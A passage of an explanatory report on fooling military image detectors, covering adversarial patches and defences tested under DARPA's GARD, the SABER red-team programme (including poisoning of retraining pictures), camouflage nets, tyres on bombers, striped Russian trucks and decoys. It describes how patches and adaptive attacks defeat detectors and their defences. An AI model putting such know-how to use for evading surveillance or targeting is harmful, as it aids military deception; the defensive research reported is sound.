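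A flood of boxes also reveals the attack. If a detector misses a truck, the analyst sees nothing unusual, but 56 boxes on one picture show that something is wrong and roughly where. A patch like this would suit someone who wants to overload a surveillance system for a few hours, but it would be a poor way to hide one truck.

The first test was very small, at 20 images, but a second test on 15 other simulated images gave almost the same result, with mAP falling from 0.60 to 0.04 and 54 false detections per image. Both tests were digital, though, and RAND's patches had also produced many false detections in digital tests and then none in the desert.

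Adding the distance sensor halved the false boxes, even though the attack could also falsify distances to some extent. In an earlier street-level test, the attacker could change only the colours. This is the more realistic case, because paint on a real truck changes its colours but not its shape. For medium-sized patches, the mAP of the camera-only detector fell from 0.48 to 0.24, while that of the detector with the distance sensor fell only from 0.58 to 0.56. These tests used ten images for each patch size.

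Adding a second sensor does not always protect a classifier. Armory also has a classifier that identifies types of land from combined radar and optical satellite images. A patch covering 5% of the image in just one sensor's data reduced the classifier's accuracy from 58% to zero. How the software combines data from its sensors seems to matter as much as the number of sensors, because corrupted data from one can override good data from the other.

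### Photographs of printed patches

GARD researchers also published APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in natural settings. They computed the patches to act as decoys, making a detector report an object that was not there, such as a person or a car. For the one detector with results in Armory, the mAP for these false objects was 0.06, so the patches seldom made the detector report the intended object.

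A companion set called DAPRICOT contains photographs of green screens, into which testers insert patches digitally with matching light. On this set, the stronger of two attacks reached an mAP of 0.91 for the imaginary objects, and JPEG compression did not reduce it. The gap between digital and printed patches is large, although the two figures are not directly comparable. Some APRICOT patches targeted other detectors, whereas the DAPRICOT testers could compute theirs for the detector under attack.

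### The handover in 2024

DARPA passed some of GARD's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which helps the whole department adopt AI. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, described the transfer at an online event reported in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. He said a sticker on a tank could make software miss the tank or label it a school bus, and that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against such stickers and against noise. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the work was ending.

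Neither Turek's remarks nor DARPA's programme page gives a DFOM or DIBD for any funded defence, so it is not publicly known whether GARD met its goals. The lasting public results are tools: Armory, APRICOT, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (a software library for attacking and defending models), and a set of deliberately simple defences from Google for people learning to test defences. Anyone can use them, including armies that want to fool American detectors, although the attacks they contain were already public.

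The AI office can adapt the defences for military use, according to Turek. They would need adapting because GARD's teams had not worked with military data. A defence that protects a pedestrian detector might work just as well on drone pictures of artillery, but that needs testing.

### How well defences against patches work

The best public measure of such defences is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 study by the Chinese researchers Zheng, Sun and colleagues. It compared 11 defences that earlier studies had tested in incompatible ways. The researchers used 13 kinds of attack to compute 94 patches against 11 detectors, then applied the patches to pictures of people to produce 94,000 images. The study does not sort the defences by who paid for them, so its results describe the field as a whole, not GARD in particular.

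Most defences find the patch and remove it before the detector searches for people. The table gives average precision for people, both as the mean over all patches and detectors and for the worst case. Without a defence, the mean was 0.31.

| Defence | How it works | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Finds areas unlike anything in normal pictures | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| PAD | Outlines suspicious areas with a large general-purpose model | 0.76 | 0.41 |
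| NAPGuard | Uses a second detector trained to find patches | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| LGS | Smooths areas where colours change abruptly | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| SAC | Outlines the patch with a small, fast model | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Zmask | Removes areas that excite the detector abnormally | 0.57 | 0.06 |

The better defences restore much of the detection performance lost to patches. If the detectors had averaged 0.90 without patches, NutNet's DFOM would be about 0.77, which is above GARD's goal for the second phase but well below the final one. The worst cases are more worrying, because an enemy will look for the patch that a defence handles badly, and even NutNet fell to 0.56 on one combination.

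Some of these methods are too slow to use on a drone. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, while NutNet took about 0.07 seconds. PAD might still be fast enough for an analyst with a few satellite pictures.

Zheng and colleagues also let the attacker know about the defence and compute the patch to beat both it and the detector. This badly weakened several defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD held up fairly well because its large model made the attacker's calculation difficult. Zmask also held up, despite its poor average, because it detects the abnormal activation that a patch causes in the detector, and an attacker who suppresses that activation also weakens the patch.

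Natural-looking patches were hard to remove, and most defences gained little or nothing against them. But the patches were also much less effective. With no defence, the detector still reached an average precision of 0.73 on people wearing one such design, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary bright patch. The patches that are hardest for software to notice therefore disrupt detection the least, which is the same trade-off that Wise and Plested found with the human eye.

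When the researchers retrained three of the defences on their own, more varied collection of patches, average precision rose by about 15 points overall. Against one design that was absent from the new training set, SAC improved from 0.04 to 0.71, but another defence rose only from 0.18 to 0.22.

A physical test used 30 printed patches, photographed with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 m. The patches became less effective with distance, and average precision without a defence rose from about 0.60 to 0.85. Defences that did well in digital tests mostly did well here too. PAD was the exception, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the images.

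That failure may be part of a wider problem with patterns that cover a whole vehicle or uniform. If a defence removes a patch from a car's roof, the detector can still find the rest of the car, but removing a pattern that covers the whole car leaves nothing to detect. Zheng and colleagues leave tests of patterns printed on clothes and cars to future work, so there is little evidence that the defences work against designs like those of the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

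An army may not need to restore the detector's score, however. GARD excluded methods that only detect an attack, because they don't give the system a correct answer. For reconnaissance, finding the pattern is often enough, as Van Etten argued. A reconnaissance unit might reasonably prefer NAPGuard, which located patches most accurately of all the defences, even though NutNet was better at detecting the people behind them.

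### SABER and the move to the field

DARPA began its second programme, SABER, because it did not know how well attacks on AI that worked in the laboratory would work in battle. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the AI. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats those results as an upper limit on what an attack could do in the field, and leaves open whether any real attack would reach it.

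SABER's main product will be a red team, a group that plays the enemy in order to find weaknesses. Contractors develop methods of attack, one of them combines the methods into a toolkit, and a government team of laboratory staff and military specialists uses them. Other contractors supply the vehicles and drones. In almost every respect SABER is the reverse of GARD:

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
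| Planned length | 48 months | 24 months |
| What DARPA pays for | Defences and a testbed | Attacks and a red team |
| Attacks allowed | Published ones only | New ones, including cyber attacks and electronic warfare |
| Systems under test | Models trained on public data | Military ground vehicles and drones |
| What counts as success | Restoring lost accuracy | Degrading the system quickly and cheaply |

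DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme "is not interested in defense", although the red team will tell the vehicles' makers what it finds.

There are two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough country. The vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, laser ranging (lidar) and radar. In the second, the red team tries to make a small helicopter-type drone fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone will probably carry only an optical camera and a thermal camera, and the red team has to consider both because defeating the optical camera alone may not stop the drone.

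DARPA's drone exercise is more relevant to camouflage than its ground vehicle exercise. In the drone scenario, jamming has cut off the operator, so the drone carries out its mission without direct human control. The ground vehicle's software has to determine whether terrain is passable. Neither exercise involves detectors like Maven's, which search satellite pictures of whole regions.

The red team will have several levels of access, from full knowledge of the detector to none. Comparing them should show how much inside knowledge helps an attacker in the field, as the *ARMOR* study did for cars under an overhead camera. The call also requires the red team to gain its own access, without being given passwords or model weights in advance. Adversarial patches must work despite changing light, weather, glare and viewing angles.

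Patterns are only one of the methods. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers have focused too much on the model and neglected what surrounds it, such as sensors, data links and the collection of training pictures. SABER will test whether an attacker can plant misleading examples in the pictures that developers use for retraining. Maven has used quick retraining to handle snow and unfamiliar tanks, but retraining also gives an enemy who can influence the new pictures a way to corrupt the software.

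Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, scores the red team with a formula that can be written as

R = 1 / (a·S + b·T + c·C)

S is the share of the vehicle's performance that survives the attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, S is 0.6. With T and C both at 0.5 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is then 1.8.

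DARPA wants R to be 40% above its starting value by the last experiment of each exercise. In this example, the red team could get there by slowing the vehicle to about 6 km/h, or by leaving it at 12 km/h and cutting the time and cost of the attack by nearly two thirds. A higher score might therefore mean that the attack is stronger or just that it is quicker and less costly to prepare, so readers would need to see the three parts separately. Time and cost still belong in the formula, because an attack that takes weeks to prepare is of little use to a truck crew.

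### Contracts and results

DARPA signed the first contracts in early 2026. BAE Systems, a British defence company with a large American arm, received one worth up to $3.9 million. It covers physical attacks, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). HigherGov's record of the contract, *HR001126CE030* (2026), lists 51 bids and dates of February 2026 to January 2028. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million in February 2026, according to an award notice on BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts.

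Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Its work is the most relevant to camouflage because it leads the development of physical attacks and will take part in field tests. Its partner, Scientific Systems Company, specialises in autonomous vehicles. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, not much more than the Pentagon requested for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone.

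No results were public by early December 2026. SIGNAL Media describes a plan for four months of preparation, then the ground-vehicle exercise, then the drone exercise. Counting from February 2026, the ground exercise would have started around June, and the drone exercise would run from about March to November 2027. Results may never appear in full, because DARPA has to approve any publication and the exercises are open only to people with a security clearance.

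DARPA states on its SABER programme web page that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The published outdoor tests from California and Adelaide do not contradict this. DARPA would probably know of a secret American success, but not necessarily of a Chinese or Russian one.

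## Nets, tyres and striped paint against automated detection

Computing an adversarial pattern requires a detector, and an army seldom has the enemy's. It can use nets, tyres and ordinary paint without one. These can affect a detector in two ways. They can cover features the detector relies on, such as the outline of a hull, the wheels and the surface texture. They can also leave the object in plain view but make it look unlike the training images, which puts it out of distribution. Either change can push the confidence score below the detection threshold, but neither is certain to.

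### The marines and the cardboard box

DARPA encountered both effects during Squad X, a programme to give infantry squads sensors that warn them of people approaching. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes this in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose retells it in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. A squad of marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to supply training data. On the seventh day Phil Root, a DARPA official, challenged eight marines to touch the robot before it detected them.

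All eight marines evaded the detector. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of his body. The box and the tree hid the human outline. The somersaulting marines were uncovered, but the detector had been trained to recognise people walking.

The story holds up in outline, but it rests on one witness. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards and otherwise agrees, but it also retells Scharre's book, which quotes Root. Only eight marines took part, and at least four went in pairs, so there were fewer than eight separate attempts. Because the detector missed all of them, the trial did not show that it could still detect a marine who simply walked up to it.

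The detector was trained on one squad walking about for six days, which is very little data by today's standards. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. The trial is better evidence of how people adapt to a detector than of what the software can do. Within a day, marines with no technical knowledge of the detector had found several ways past it using things that were lying around.

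### What a camouflage net does

Armies hung nets over equipment long before automated detection existed. Lone Sentry's *German Chemical Warfare Vehicles*, a web copy of an American bulletin from the Second World War, describes Soviet nets about 12 feet square, woven with shreds of matting or paper. Crews joined several nets to hide guns, tanks and trucks from aircraft, and added grass and twigs.

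Many of the nets in photographs from Ukraine are barriers against drones rather than camouflage. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukrainian forces have hung such nets along the T0514 highway and other roads to stop attack drones from reaching the vehicles below. These nets may do nothing to hide a truck from a camera.

A camouflage net works in visible light by replacing a vehicle's straight edges with irregular shapes and shadows, and by covering the parts that identify it, such as the turret and wheels. Ordinary nets do little else, but multispectral covers also have coatings or threads that work against infrared cameras and radar.

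The infrared layer has to mask the vehicle's heat. A thermal camera records radiation, which depends on a surface's temperature and its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how readily it radiates. Ordinary paint has an emissivity of roughly 0.95. Suppose a cover with an emissivity of 0.6 lies on a hull at 50 °C, under a clear sky that radiates as if it were at −10 °C. The cover emits less heat than paint would and reflects some of the cold sky, so it appears to be at about 30 °C. Against ground at 20 °C, it stands out much less than paint would. But once the hull has cooled to 20 °C, the cover appears to be at about 9 °C, and the vehicle shows up as a cold patch. An air gap between hull and cover helps when the hull is hot, but no single coating suits both conditions.

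Conductive threads scatter or absorb part of the radar signal, so less of it returns to the sender. A layer that works against one sensor can make the cover easier for another to detect. A continuous metal coating, for example, would hold back heat very well but reflect radar strongly. This is one reason a multispectral cover costs more than a plain net, which needs only mesh, strips of cloth and labour.

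A vehicle's crew has to take down a loose net before driving off and put it up again at the next stop. Wheel and track marks may lead straight to the net, and radar that detects moving objects will find a truck on the road even if it is covered. Large aircraft are even harder to hide with nets, which is why the Dutch researchers of 2020 tried patches instead.

Fitted covers avoid part of this problem because they travel with the vehicle. In return, they follow its shape.

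### Nets against a detector

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how nets affect detection, which very few public studies have done. The work comes from TNO, the Dutch institute that also tested the aircraft patches. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on web photographs of seven of those types with and without camouflage.

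The detector's mAP was 0.87 on bare vehicles, 0.75 on vehicles with multispectral covers, 0.60 on vehicles under nets and 0.54 on vehicles covered with foliage. This order would fit shape mattering most, and Stein and colleagues explain that nets and branches break up the silhouette, while a multispectral cover changes the surface and leaves most of the edges where they were. The multispectral figure is the least reliable, because the researchers could find photographs of only four vehicle types with such covers. Ordinary photographs also cannot show how these covers perform against heat sensors and radar, which is much of the reason for buying them.

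The nets probably hid far fewer than a third of the vehicles, even though mAP fell by about a third, from 0.87 to 0.60. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were easy to see in them. The detector had difficulty telling the types apart, since six of the seven have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks. If it labels a netted Leopard 2 as an American M1A2, the error counts in mAP as both a missed Leopard 2 and a false M1A2, although a drone operator would still have found a tank.

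The effect of nets could be larger or smaller from the air. A net seen from 100 m or more covers a larger share of the few pixels that show the vehicle, so it may hide the vehicle altogether. But some of the measured drop may not be due to the nets. The netted and bare vehicles were photographed in different scenes, and crews tend to put up nets in woods and fields, where the background also makes vehicles harder to detect. Stein and colleagues also tested only one detector. Their study makes it plausible that nets work on software as well as on people, but it gives no detection rate that an army could plan with.

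### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car or truck tyres laid on top. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, The War Zone counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on them at Engels-2, an air base roughly 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. The tyres lay along the upper fuselage and, on some of the Tu-95s, along the wings.

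The War Zone thought the tyres were more likely there to confuse missiles than to serve as crude armour against drones, as some observers had assumed. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official said that the missile flies to a set location by satellite navigation, then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches a stored picture. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match. Tyres would break up the aircraft's shape in infrared.

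The timing is consistent with the tyres being a response to the land-attack Neptune. Ukraine first used the missile on 23 August 2023, against an air-defence system in Crimea, and a satellite photographed tyres at Engels-2 on 28 August. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base repeatedly before then, but no tyres had appeared.

The distances fit the missile explanation less well. The land-attack Neptune had a reported range of about 400 km, so it could not have reached Engels-2 without a smaller warhead and more fuel. Ukraine's Storm Shadow missiles carry a similar seeker, but the countries that supplied them did not allow their use inside Russia. If the tyres were meant to counter missiles, Russia was preparing for a threat that did not yet reach that base. This is quite possible, since Russia had already repainted Black Sea Fleet warships at about the time Ukraine received Storm Shadow.

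The armour theory has its own problem: tyres burn, so a small drone that would otherwise only have damaged the aircraft might set fire to them. Ground crews also have to remove the tyres before every flight and lay them out again afterwards, which is a lot of work on a heavy bomber.

A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example in a public discussion of AI. If you are looking for a plane from above and somebody puts tyres on its wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented the remark as confirmation of its theory.

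Moore's remarks give the theory only limited support. Moore described an effect on software and, at least in the remarks that The War Zone quotes, did not report any knowledge of Russian intentions. The effect also differs slightly from the one in the theory. A missile seeker of this type compares the scene with a stored picture of its target, whereas an object detector has learned from many pictures of many aircraft. Tyres might defeat one without affecting the other.

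Moore's claim about detectors is still believable. In the 2020 Dutch study, a large patch of random noise on an aircraft cut an older detector's average precision by about half. Tyres spread over the fuselage and wings cover a similar or larger area. But Moore did not name the models or say how often they failed, and no public study seems to have measured this. It would be easy to measure by running a few publicly available detectors on commercial satellite pictures of the same bombers with and without tyres.

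None of this hid the bombers from people. Journalists could count them by type in commercial satellite pictures, tyres and all.

### Striped trucks

Photographs of Russian army trucks painted in black and white stripes began to circulate in the last days of May 2026. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a report in The Telegraph, Ukrainian strikes between 30 and 180 km behind the front had quadrupled since February, and the monitoring group Tochnyi had located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May alone. Hornet drones caused much of the damage.

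According to Newdick, the photographs showed two makes of heavy truck, Ural and KamAZ, and at least two patterns, one of nearly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. On some trucks, the painters had apparently just brushed white over the standard dark green. Only a few pictures had appeared by then, so the stripes may have been an experiment by a few units.

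The pattern resembles dazzle camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917 to make it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course, speed and distance. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express considers the Russian imitation a misunderstanding. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, reports the outlet's argument that target-recognition software does not measure distance and movement as naval gunners did, so dazzle has no such estimates to distort.

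That is right about the history, but stripes that fail to confuse anyone about a truck's speed could still make the truck look unlike the detector's training pictures. Todd Humphreys, the aerospace engineer in Texas, made this case to RFE/RL, saying that the paint pushes the vehicles out of distribution. Geert De Cubber of the Belgian military academy agreed that patterns absent from the drone's training data "would certainly have an effect" on the detector. Neither said how large the effect would be, and neither had tested Ukraine's software.

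Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on army television on 3 June that his men would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. A commander would say this whether or not the paint worked. The spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, was more careful. He told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians keep adapting, but declined to give specifics.

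Several Russian war bloggers quoted by Charter 97 (2026) also doubted that the paint would work. One thought the stripes useless against a manually controlled drone. The channel Two Majors joked that they would help only if the KamAZ were driving in a herd of zebras. It also reported showing the camouflage to Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which all recognised the truck and identified it as camouflaged.

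This is the closest thing to a public test of the stripes, but it is weak evidence of how well they work against a Hornet. Chatbots run on data-centre hardware and are trained on a very wide range of images, while the software on a cheap drone has to be small and is trained mainly on pictures of Russian equipment. The bloggers were probably also using a clear photograph taken from the ground. The test does suggest that the stripes leave enough of the truck visible for a stronger model to recognise it. Paint should become less effective as drones carry better computers or send ambiguous images back to more powerful ones.

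UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* reports Defense Express's remark that a drone operator using a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, that the engine and body give off heat whatever their colour. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, adds that much depends on how the drone combines its thermal and visible-light cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature. By day the sun warms black stripes more than white ones, so a thermal camera might pick up a faint version of the pattern, but the hot engine and exhaust would still stand out.

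Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield resembles them and any truck that has them is Russian. Van Etten found the same weakness in adversarial patches. Stripes would be worse in one respect. A good detector should be uncertain about an ordinary green truck, which might be Ukrainian or civilian, but a striped truck deep in occupied territory would leave no such doubt.

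No public count covering the months since June compares how often drones hit striped and plain trucks. Strike footage would not fill the gap, because it shows that striped trucks can be hit but leaves out the trucks that drones overlooked. A fair comparison would require knowing how many trucks of each kind used the same roads on the same days, and how many of the drones overhead were searching with software. The Russian army could estimate the truck numbers, and the Ukrainian army the drone numbers.

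### How long a paint scheme lasts

Developers can teach a detector to recognise a new appearance by adding pictures of it to the training set and retraining. Somebody first has to notice the problem, and Ukraine learned of the stripes from photographs that Russian soldiers and bloggers posted. The developers must then gather and label pictures, retrain the detector, check that it has not become worse at detecting ordinary trucks, and load the new version onto the drones.

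Humphreys expects that retraining the software would take thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and it would have to be retrained again. Moore described the same problem in 2024. If it takes six months to teach the software to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, the work has gained very little. Moore's remedy was to let soldiers in the field label new pictures and retrain the models themselves.

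How much repainting protects the trucks depends on R, the number of days it takes to get a retrained detector into the drones after a new scheme appears, and P, the number of days between repaintings. If each scheme fools the detector completely until the update arrives, the trucks are protected for a share R/P of the time, or all of the time if R is longer than P. If the update takes Moore's six months and the trucks are repainted every 30 days, they are always protected. If the developers need only three days, which seems possible given that contractors retrained Maven's detectors overnight in 2022, the trucks are protected one day in ten.

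On the other nine days the paint may be worse than none, because a detector that has learned the stripes will find a striped truck more easily than a green one. The Russians would therefore have to repaint as soon as the drones' software was updated, without knowing when that happened. They also have to repaint each truck by hand, whereas one update can serve every drone. But paint costs almost nothing, and if crews paint every truck differently, the detector has no single pattern to learn.

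Stein and colleagues tested whether developers could prepare a detector for camouflage without photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They had the image-editing model Qwen draw nets, foliage or multispectral covers onto their 360 photographs of bare vehicles, which gave 1,080 altered pictures. For comparison, they laid plain black bars across the photographs. In each case, altered pictures made up a quarter of the training mix and the originals made up the rest. The table gives the detector's mAP on real photographs.

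| Camouflage in the test photographs | Trained on bare vehicles only | With black bars | With drawn-on camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nets | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Foliage | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Multispectral covers | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Training on images with drawn-on camouflage recovered 55% of the performance the detector lost to nets and 62% of what it lost to foliage, without making it worse on bare vehicles. If the same holds for paint, Ukraine's developers do not need thousands of photographs of striped trucks. They could draw stripes on their existing pictures of green trucks as soon as the first photograph of a striped one appeared.

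Training with black bars recovered about a third of the performance lost to nets, even though the bars don't resemble camouflage. The detector apparently learned to recognise a vehicle from only part of it. Newdick wonders how hard it would be to overcome an infinite supply of dazzle patterns. This result suggests that developers may not have to train against each one separately, because training on many kinds of odd surface could help a detector handle unfamiliar ones.

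Neither kind of alteration helped with the multispectral covers, however, and the detector may even have become slightly worse. Qwen drew these covers badly, probably because it had seen few pictures of them. When the researchers tuned it on 14 examples and made half the training mix altered pictures, the mAP on multispectral covers rose to 0.80. Across all the camouflaged photographs, though, it was only 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the version in the table. Retraining a detector to find one disguise can therefore make it worse at finding others, so an army that keeps retraining has to keep checking the disguises it dealt with earlier.

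Retraining can also produce false detections. Marijan warns that if developers train too aggressively on one pattern, the software may start flagging similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. The supply roads in occupied Ukraine carry civilian traffic, so such mistakes can kill people. De Cubber told RFE/RL that developers deliberately keep a military detector's range of targets narrow, so that one trained on military buses does not also mark school buses. This makes the detector easier to evade, because a truck need only look a little less like a military truck to be missed.

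A later change of paint exploits this more directly than stripes do. Shortly before autumn, Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of Mariupol who runs a centre that studies the occupation, reported that the Russians had begun painting military trucks orange instead of the usual blue. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* quotes him as unsure whether this was an attempt to confuse AI, a seasonal trend or simply the end of the blue paint. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* suggests that a painted army truck could pass from the air for a road-building machine, fuel tanker or municipal vehicle, since orange and blue are typical colours for these.

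If that is the purpose, the paint works on people as well as software. An operator can recognise a zebra-striped truck at once as Russian and military, but has to spend time checking an orange one and may let it go. Retraining is also much less help against orange paint. Developers can safely teach a detector that zebra stripes mean a target, because no civilian drives a striped truck, but if they teach it that orange trucks are targets, it will propose strikes on road crews. The Russian army would be making its own trucks somewhat safer by endangering the civilians who drive real orange trucks.

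By November, Russian troops on these roads were also setting out mannequins in uniform beside mock machine guns as decoys for the drones, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026).

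## Decoys and inflatables against automated reconnaissance

Decoys, like the mannequins beside the Russian supply roads, raise a detector's confidence in a false object. This is usually easier than lowering its confidence in a real one with nets or paint, because of how developers train the detector. They use pictures of launchers in mud, snow and shade, from every side and partly covered, so that it will report anything shaped like a launcher. A plywood copy with the right outline has most of the features the detector was trained on.

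A decoy can be made from photographs of the real launcher, without the enemy's detector or the close stand-in needed to design an adversarial pattern. Any detector that can find the launcher should also respond to a good copy of it, so decoys should transfer between detectors much better than patterns do.

Developers cannot simply train a detector to ignore dummies. In a satellite picture at 30 cm per pixel, a 7 m tank hull is about 23 pixels long, and the slightly rounded edge of an inflatable takes up less than one pixel. A detector that rejects everything odd will also reject real launchers that are damaged or have branches on them. Training a detector to recognise vehicles under nets and foliage, as Stein and colleagues did, probably makes the problem worse, because a detector that needs less evidence to report a tank is likely to accept more dummies. They did not test this.

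Most detectors also have no label for decoys. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight common types of detector on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks, from military sites in France and Norway. The study merged all vehicles into one class, so it didn't measure whether a detector could tell a real vehicle from a decoy. The best type scored an average precision of just under 0.3. Off-the-shelf software therefore still misses many real vehicles, and the fewer real targets an attacker finds, the larger the share of strikes that hit decoys.

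### The arithmetic of wasted strikes

Suppose an army has R real launchers and D decoys. The attacker finds each real launcher at a rate r and accepts each decoy as real at a rate q. On average the attacker accepts Rr launchers and Dq decoys, and if every accepted target receives one strike, the share of strikes wasted is

Dq / (Dq + Rr)

The table works this out for 10 launchers and 20 decoys.

| Case | r | q | Launchers struck | Decoys struck | Share wasted |
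|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 1/2 |
| The army hides its launchers better | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 2/3 |
| The attacker recognises more decoys | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 1/4 |
| The attacker raises the confidence threshold | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |

Hiding the launchers better has the same effect on the wasted share as doubling the number of decoys to 40, but it also saves three launchers. Nets and decoys therefore complement each other. An attacker may accept wasting some missiles on decoys because, as the last row shows, a higher threshold saves six missiles compared with the starting point but lets two more launchers escape.

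The decoys save launchers only when the attacker is short of missiles or time. In the starting case they save none, because the attacker has enough missiles for every target. An attacker with six missiles would hit six launchers if there were no decoys. With decoys, it would have 12 accepted targets and, choosing among them at random, would hit three launchers on average. If the army also hid its launchers better, the average would fall to two.

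On price alone, striking a possible decoy is worthwhile if p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance that the target is real, V is the value of the real thing and C is the cost of the weapon. The NZ Herald puts the price of a real M777 howitzer at about £3 million, the missiles that Russia uses on the dummies at up to £5 million, and the small attack drone that destroyed a British-donated tank at about £24,000. A £5 million missile costs more than the howitzer, so firing it is a loss even if the gun is real. Using the drone is worthwhile if the chance that the gun is real is above 0.8%, provided the drone has nothing better to attack.

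Prices are a crude guide because they leave out the people a gun could kill if it is spared and the risk of running out of missiles. But comparing them explains why dummies still draw fire years after both armies learned of them. Sandboxx, an American military news site, similarly notes that holding fire on something that looks like a threat can be a worse mistake than shooting at a decoy. As attack drones get cheaper, each successful decoy wastes less of the enemy's money.

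### What the dummies are made of

Volunteers in western Ukraine began by building copies of the Stugna, an anti-tank missile launcher, from metal, wood and plastic drainpipes, and sent about 200 to the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024). The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that one volunteer group had supplied about 160 copies of the M777. The steel company Metinvest has supplied more than 250 dummies, including howitzers and radar stations, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024). Online.UA's *AFU found a way to outwit the Russian army at the front* reports that volunteers were also planning copies of the Patriot, an American air defence system.

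Plywood decoys look right to an ordinary camera but give off too little heat, so Metinvest adds some metal to them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Armed Forces' equipment allegedly destroyed by Russians*. Kyiv Post reports that the Czech company Inflatech weaves metallic fibres into the fabric of its inflatable decoys to imitate the heat and radar signatures of real equipment, and puts some models on small tracked platforms so that they can move. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes Victor Talanov's inflatables, which have a built-in heat source. Most inflatable tanks weigh under 100 kg, according to the Indian Centre for Air Power Studies (2024).

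Russia has its own manufacturer of inflatable decoys, Rusbal, and an engineer regiment that specialises in camouflage and inflatables. It also buys decoys from China. The Telegraph found advertisements for inflatable jets, tanks and air defence systems on Chinese and Russian trading sites, according to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026). One of the makers, Gauss, advertises its products as proven in battle and undercuts Rusbal, according to Portal Obronny's *Chińskie dmuchane atrapy na froncie na Ukrainie*. The manufacturers claim in their sales material that some models imitate heat and radio signals.

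| Dummy | Price | Time to set up | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stugna launcher | $30, down from $100 | – | Volunteers, in Euromaidan Press |
| M777 howitzer, plywood flat pack | $500–600 | – | Volunteers, to the BBC |
| M777 howitzer, another group's design | – | 3 minutes, two people, no tools | Volunteers, to the BBC |
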